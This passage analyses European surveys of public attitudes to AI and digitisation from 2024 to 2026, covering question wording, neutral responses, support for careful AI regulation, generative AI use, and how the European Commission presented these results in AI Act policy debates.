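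Eurobarometer notes that it added an introduction and extra words to the question about effects on the economy, society and quality of life. The 2017 survey asked about the impact of digital technologies, according to Participation Pool's *Eurobarometer “Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life”*. In 2024, respondents had just heard about ChatGPT and the monitoring of workers when they were asked the question, which explicitly included AI. Some of the decline could come from this broader subject.

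The new wording is unlikely to account for the whole fall in positive views of the effect on the economy. These views fell in all 27 countries, but by 20 points in Poland and 19 in Austria, compared with 3 in Slovenia and 5 in Spain. Every country received the same new question, so the wording alone would explain these differences only if the mention of AI had reduced positive answers far more in Poland than in Slovenia. The share who saw a negative economic effect also rose by 10 points, so most of the change was towards negative answers rather than "don't know".

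The four agreement statements are the closest match. The questionnaire marks new statements N and altered ones M, and these four have neither mark. But agreement fell on all of them, both favourable and unfavourable, by between 4 and 8 points. One explanation is that people really did become less worried about jobs and, separately, less enthusiastic about robots. Another is that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, was weaker in 2024. If that lowered agreement with every statement by about 5 points, it would account for all but 1 to 3 points of the decline in job fears. The decline in Germany is harder to explain this way, because agreement with the two job statements fell by 19 and 18 points there.

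The answers about digital skills are another reason not to read modified trends too literally. The share who felt sufficiently skilled for their current job fell by 7 points, while the share who felt ready for a future job rose by 9. A change in actual skills is unlikely to explain both.

Views of technology's economic and social effects had probably worsened by 2024, though it is unclear from the survey by how much. Fear of job losses may have eased somewhat, and there is no good evidence of a trend in approval of AI at work.

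A second survey supports the first of these conclusions. *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), or Special Eurobarometer 557, is based on interviews from September and October 2024. It found that 55% of EU respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on our way of life over the next 20 years, down 6 points from 2021. Another 35% expected a negative effect, according to Verian's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AI had the lowest positive share of nine technologies, compared with 56% for nuclear energy and 87% for renewable energy.

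Eurobarometer urges caution about the 6-point decline, because the pandemic had forced 15 of the 27 member states to use online questionnaires wholly or partly in 2021. These included Luxembourg, Latvia and Ireland, which recorded the largest declines. But the 15 did not include Germany, France, Italy, Spain or Poland, and they have only about a fifth of the EU's population. Even if the change of method had lowered the result by 10 points in each of them, it would explain only about 2 of the 6 points in the EU average.

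Special Eurobarometer 557 also shows that a country's position on one question predicts little about its position on another. Portugal had the second-highest share of people who expected AI to have a positive effect over 20 years (68%), months after it tied for last place on robots and AI at work.

### How many people have no firm opinion?

Only 6% of respondents in the 2025 survey answered "don't know" to the question about robots and AI at work, which suggests that the public has made up its mind. A later poll by the company Mandate, described in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026), suggests instead that many people are undecided. It surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. The share who were neutral about AI's merits or did not know was 41% in Germany, 43% in Poland, 44% in France,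 and 45% in Hungary and Italy.

Much of this difference probably comes from the answer options. The Eurobarometer question had two positive answers, two negative ones and no neutral option. Interviewers recorded "don't know" only if the respondent volunteered it. A person with mixed feelings therefore had to pick a side or say they didn't know, and "fairly positively" is an easy choice for someone who is not particularly worried.

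Special Eurobarometer 557, conducted by the same polling company, did offer a middle answer. Asked whether they trust scientific research that uses AI, 38% of respondents said they did, 25% said they did not, and 35% said "neither". The questions were about different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but 35% is much closer to Mandate's results than to 6%.

Dessewffy concludes that much of continental Europe has not yet formed a view. That may be true of many people, but his figures combine neutral answers with "don't know". Someone who has thought carefully about AI and expects its benefits and harms to cancel out would also give a neutral answer. Dessewffy does not report the wording of the question, and the poll took place about two years after the Eurobarometer interviews.

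In Mandate's poll, 35% of continental Europeans said that AI's effects on society were already negative. In the 2025 survey, 33% said this of digital technologies including AI. If the two questions are comparable, these similar shares suggest that the neutral option in Mandate's poll mostly attracted people who would otherwise have answered positively. The 62% who approved of robots and AI at work may likewise include many who would have chosen a neutral answer if offered one.

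The results on jobs also changed with the wording. Special Eurobarometer 557 reversed the statement, asking whether AI and automation "will create more jobs than they will eliminate". It found that 40% disagreed, 30% agreed and 26% chose the middle answer. Among those who took a side, 57% expected a net loss of jobs, compared with 71% in the 2025 survey, where agreeing meant expecting a loss. The two results are consistent if 14% of those who take a side would agree with either version and about two thirds of the rest expect a net loss.

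## The 2026 question on regulating AI, and how EU institutions use the surveys

The 2025 survey's question about workplace rules mentioned no drawbacks, so respondents could call every rule important. The 2026 survey, Special Eurobarometer 572, asked people to choose between two positions on AI, each with a stated drawback. According to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026), one position was that AI development should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if AI developers "face some constraints". The other was that it should have "as few restrictions as possible", even if this means "some safety risks". Across the EU, 80% chose careful regulation and 15% chose minimal restrictions.

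The polling institutes interviewed 26,494 people in all 27 member states, according to MaltaToday's *Malta has EU's highest use of generative AI*. The shares for the two positions add up to 95% in the EU and 98% in Belgium (80% and 18%), which suggests that each respondent picked one position and a few gave no answer. The Brussels Times instead describes the positions as statements that people agreed with, which would make them ordinary agreement questions.

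The margin of error is less than 1 point for the EU figure but larger for national results. In Malta, 84% chose regulation, but with 518 interviews the margin is 3.2 points, so Malta only just stands out from the EU average.

### Why this is better evidence of support for regulation

The 2026 question made respondents choose between two opposing positions, so a tendency to agree with the interviewer can't explain the result. That tendency could explain part of the 84% in the 2025 survey who agreed that robots and AI require careful management. The 74% who called a ban on fully automated decisions important had no reason to say otherwise unless they disliked the idea. Someone could have given both answers and still wanted the government to leave AI companies mostly alone. The 2026 question offered that view as an option, and only 15% chose it.

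Some respondents will have picked a side without thinking about it. Suppose a quarter of the sample had no view and all of them chose regulation because it sounded responsible. Without them, regulation would still lead by 55 to 15. The survey is therefore fairly secure evidence of a majority for regulation, though not of its exact size.

The polling company YouGov asked a similar question in seven EU countries in 2025 and found smaller majorities for regulation. Depending on the country, 55% to 73% thought it more important that governments regulate AI effectively. Euronews reports that 11% to 20% preferred free development, even if the industry is less regulated. The seven countries include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, and have about three quarters of the EU's population. Even if all seven had matched Spain's 73%, the highest figure, and everyone in the other 20 countries had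 chosen regulation, the EU average would only just have reached 80%.

The difference more likely comes from how the pollsters asked than from a shift in opinion within a few months. In the country where 55% chose regulation in the YouGov survey, at least 25% must have chosen neither side, compared with about 5% in the Eurobarometer. YouGov surveys people online, where "don't know" is usually visible on the screen. Support for free development was about the same in both surveys, so many undecided people seem to choose regulation when an interviewer presses them.

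### What the question leaves out

Of the two drawbacks, "some safety risks" is more unpleasant than "some constraints", because the risks could affect anyone, while the constraints are vague and fall on AI developers, whom few respondents will ever meet. The word "carefully" also makes regulation sound sensible before respondents have heard what it would involve.

Adding such a mild drawback to the question seems to have reduced support for regulation only a little. In the 2024 survey on the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital targets for 2030, respondents rated how important it is for public authorities to shape AI and other digital technologies so that they respect European rights and values. That question mentioned no drawback, and almost eight in ten said this was important (ESMARTCITY, 2024). The two questions cover somewhat different subjects, so the comparison is rough. People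 either willingly accept constraints on developers or hardly noticed them as a drawback.

The 2026 survey also found that 82% wanted the EU to depend less on digital technologies from elsewhere, but only 58% would switch to an EU-based provider if it cost slightly more. Switching providers is different from supporting a policy, and some people may have had reasons other than price for not switching. Still, the result suggests that support for regulation would probably have been below 80% if the question had said that the rules would make AI tools more expensive or delay their release in Europe.

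The question also does not specify any rules, so the 80% must include both people who want a government licence for every large AI model and people who find existing EU law strict enough. Someone who thinks the law is a little too strict but does not want "as few restrictions as possible" would probably also have chosen careful regulation.

The choice also doesn't measure how much people care. It had no equivalent of "very important", so a respondent who would change their vote over AI counts the same as one who has little interest in it. The large neutral shares in Mandate's poll suggest that many opinions on AI are weak. Dessewffy nevertheless reads that poll as a demand for rules rather than bans, and the Belgian results fit this reading. According to The Brussels Times, 66% of Belgians wanted the EU to speed up the development and take-up of AI. Since 80% chose careful regulation, at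 least 46% must have wanted both.

### Use of generative AI and obstacles to it

About 40% of Europeans use generative AI at least weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026). Daily use varies about threefold between countries.

| Use generative AI every day | In personal life | For work or study |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | 38% | 39% |
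| Cyprus | 30% | 29% |
| Belgium | 25% | 26% |
| EU average | 20% | 20% |
| Portugal | 13% | 14% |

Malta, which has the highest AI use, was also slightly above average in its support for regulation. 52% of Maltese named AI and automation among the technologies that would have the most positive impact over the next decade, compared with 39% in the EU. As with the workplace rules in the 2025 survey, people can evidently want rules without disliking the technology.

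HTN also reports that 69% of existing users had increased their use over the past year. That figure excludes people who tried a chatbot and stopped using it, so it overstates satisfaction among those who have tried the technology.

The estimate of 40% may be somewhat high. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an article on data.europa.eu, reports data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showing that 32.7% had used generative AI in the previous three months. Weekly users would also be counted in that figure, so it should be the larger of the two. The Eurobarometer also includes people over 74, who presumably use AI very little, and this should lower its estimate. Use has been growing quickly, which may explain the gap if Eurostat's interviews were earlier. The Eurobarometer sample may also contain too many frequent users.

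The most common obstacles to using generative AI, or using it more, were privacy or data protection (39%), inaccurate information (36%), and ethical problems or misuse (32%), according to the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). Respondents could evidently name more than one, since these shares total more than 100%. Belgians worried more than the EU average about accuracy (40%) and the environment (26%, against 20%). Because the EU averages combine people who use AI every day despite their worries with people who avoid it, they can't show how many would start using it if the privacy problem were solved.

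In the same notice, the Commission made two claims about change over time that the results it cited don't support. It wrote that the 2026 results "expose deeper concerns" than those of 2025, but by its own account the 2026 survey concentrated on barriers to using AI, while the 2025 results it mentioned were about rights and values. It also wrote that Europeans are "increasingly demanding safeguards", citing the 80%, but gave no earlier figure for comparison.

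### What smaller companies answered

Employers are only a small group of respondents in the Special Eurobarometers. In October 2026 the Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies, which EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) summarises. Of these companies, 42% use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21% plan to.

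This does not mean that AI use in companies has doubled since 2025, when Eurostat put it at 20%. The Eurobarometer figure includes algorithmic management, which may be just a program that draws up a rota without AI, and the two surveys cover different companies.

The percentages for particular purposes must be shares of the companies that already use such systems, because 47% named customer service and only 42% of all companies use any system. The 36% that use them to monitor performance and productivity would then be about 15% of all companies surveyed. In the 2025 survey, 63% of the public viewed the monitoring of workers negatively.

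Almost half of the companies (49%) do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. 90% say that people make these decisions, and only 2% of decisions are fully automated. If this is accurate, the ban on fully automated decisions that 74% of the public called important would affect few smaller companies. But these are the employers' own descriptions. A manager who approves whatever the software recommends could also say that a person decided, and workers might describe the same arrangement differently.

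Legal uncertainty was a barrier for 49%, about the same share as high investment costs (50%) and a lack of expertise (48%). This figure can be used to argue for or against new rules, since a company may be uncertain because it faces too many rules, because the rules are unclear, or because lawmakers keep changing the date on which they apply. The announcement presents the planned Quality Jobs Act, which would cover algorithmic management, as a way to give companies more clarity and protect workers better. The 49% supports the claim that many companies want clarity, but it doesn't show whether they want this law or would prefer fewer rules.

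### The Commission's account of the 2025 survey

In February 2025 the European Commission announced the results of the survey on AI at work and wrote in the heading that most Europeans support the use of AI in the workplace. Several descriptions in the announcement overstate what respondents said.

| Result of the 2025 survey | The Commission's description |
|---|---|
| 53% agreed that robots and AI can be used to make accurate decisions at work | A majority "supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work" |
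| 73% agreed that they increase the pace at which workers complete tasks | Over 70% believe they "improve productivity" |
| 84% agreed that they require careful management | Careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace" |
| 50% saw a positive effect of digital technologies on their job | "Most people" see a positive impact on their jobs |

The release's description of decisions is the most misleading, because the survey statement concerned only what the machines can do. The release left out that 74% of the same respondents considered a ban on fully automated decisions important. Anyone who read only the release would have thought Europeans were ready to let software make personnel decisions, when 78% had a negative view of automatic dismissal.

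The productivity claim apparently rests on the statement about pace, which is not necessarily favourable. The data portal repeats this interpretation and calls the result the survey's "most positive finding". The portal is more careful about decisions, reporting that 53% believe AI can "support accurate decisions" and that 38% are sceptical. Two official EU websites therefore give quite different accounts of the same question.

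The Commission used these results to support bringing digital technologies and AI into workplaces to raise innovation and productivity. It wrote that they align with this objective of the Competitiveness Compass, its economic strategy. The 62% who viewed robots and AI at work positively give the objective some support, but approval of the eight specific uses averaged only 40%. The survey gives much stronger support for adopting AI that makes work safer than for adopting AI in general.

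Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible for jobs and skills, was more cautious in the same release. She said AI must both help and protect workers, and that the Commission would look at how existing rules apply to the labour market. The five workplace rules were popular, which is consistent with her statement, but she promised only a review and didn't cite any survey result as the reason for it.

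### The 2026 survey in the debate on the AI Act

The trade-off question appears in a formal policy document, the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), which went to the European Parliament and the member states' governments in June 2026. The Commission lists the EU's plans for AI, including large computing centres and a general AI law, the AI Act, and then writes that "societal demand" matches this readiness. As evidence, it cites the 59% of citizens who use AI tools in their personal lives, the around four in five who support the development of EU-owned AI tools, and the similar share who want careful regulation "even if this slows down developers".

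Respondents had heard about "some constraints", not slower development. A duty to keep records, for example, constrains a developer without necessarily slowing development, so the new wording makes people appear willing to accept more than they were asked to. The share for EU-owned tools also seems too high, since both HTN and The Brussels Times give it as 74%.

The figures support some parts of the Commission's argument better than others. The 80% figure is reasonable evidence that Europeans want a law on AI safety, and the 74% figure is reasonable evidence that they like the idea of European tools. The 59% figure is weak evidence of demand for European computing centres, because the best-known tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are American.

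Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU legislation, reproduces the report's press release, which has a section headed "Public support for EU's digital policy". The section's main figure is the 79% who want digital policy to be a priority. They may want this because they approve of what the EU is doing or because they think it is doing too little. Only 51% thought the EU protects their digital rights well, up from 44% a year earlier.

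The European Commission's page for its *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) gives the result as "80% support careful regulation of Artificial Intelligence" and omits both drawbacks. This makes it read like the result of an ordinary agreement question, although including the drawbacks had made it better evidence. The same page lists the "AI omnibus", a set of amendments to the AI Act, among the measures that strengthen Europe's technology.

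Parliament had approved those amendments the day before the survey came out. According to The Brussels Times, they postpone some obligations for companies that produce "high-risk" AI systems, exempt machinery from overlapping requirements, and narrow the definition of a safety component. They also ban tools that generate non-consensual nude images. Campaigners said the changes would favour large American companies. A Commission spokesperson answered that the amendments bring "simpler, innovation-friendly rules" while strengthening protection for citizens.

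The 80% weakens the claim that the public wanted lighter obligations for developers, since respondents said they accept constraints on developers for the sake of safety. But it doesn't show that they oppose the omnibus. Most of the AI Act remains, and a person who wants careful regulation might accept a delay if the rules worked better afterwards, or might consider the delay careless. To find out, the Commission would have had to ask about the postponement itself, explaining the reason for it and what protection people would go without in the meantime.

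The timing also makes it unlikely that the survey shaped the amendments. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, about three months before the interviews began. The Commission published the 80% figure before the full results, so members of Parliament could have known it when they voted, but they still approved the postponement. The ban on nude-image tools was a new restriction, but the survey's question about regulation did not mention such tools.

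Another dispute, over training AI on Europeans' public posts, was under way by December 2026. Meta argues that existing data protection law allows it to do this, and the EU was considering writing that argument into law, according to Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026). The 39% who named privacy or data protection as an obstacle to using generative AI would give opponents only indirect support. A person may be unwilling to type private details into a chatbot without minding that a company trains on their public posts, and the reverse is just as possible.
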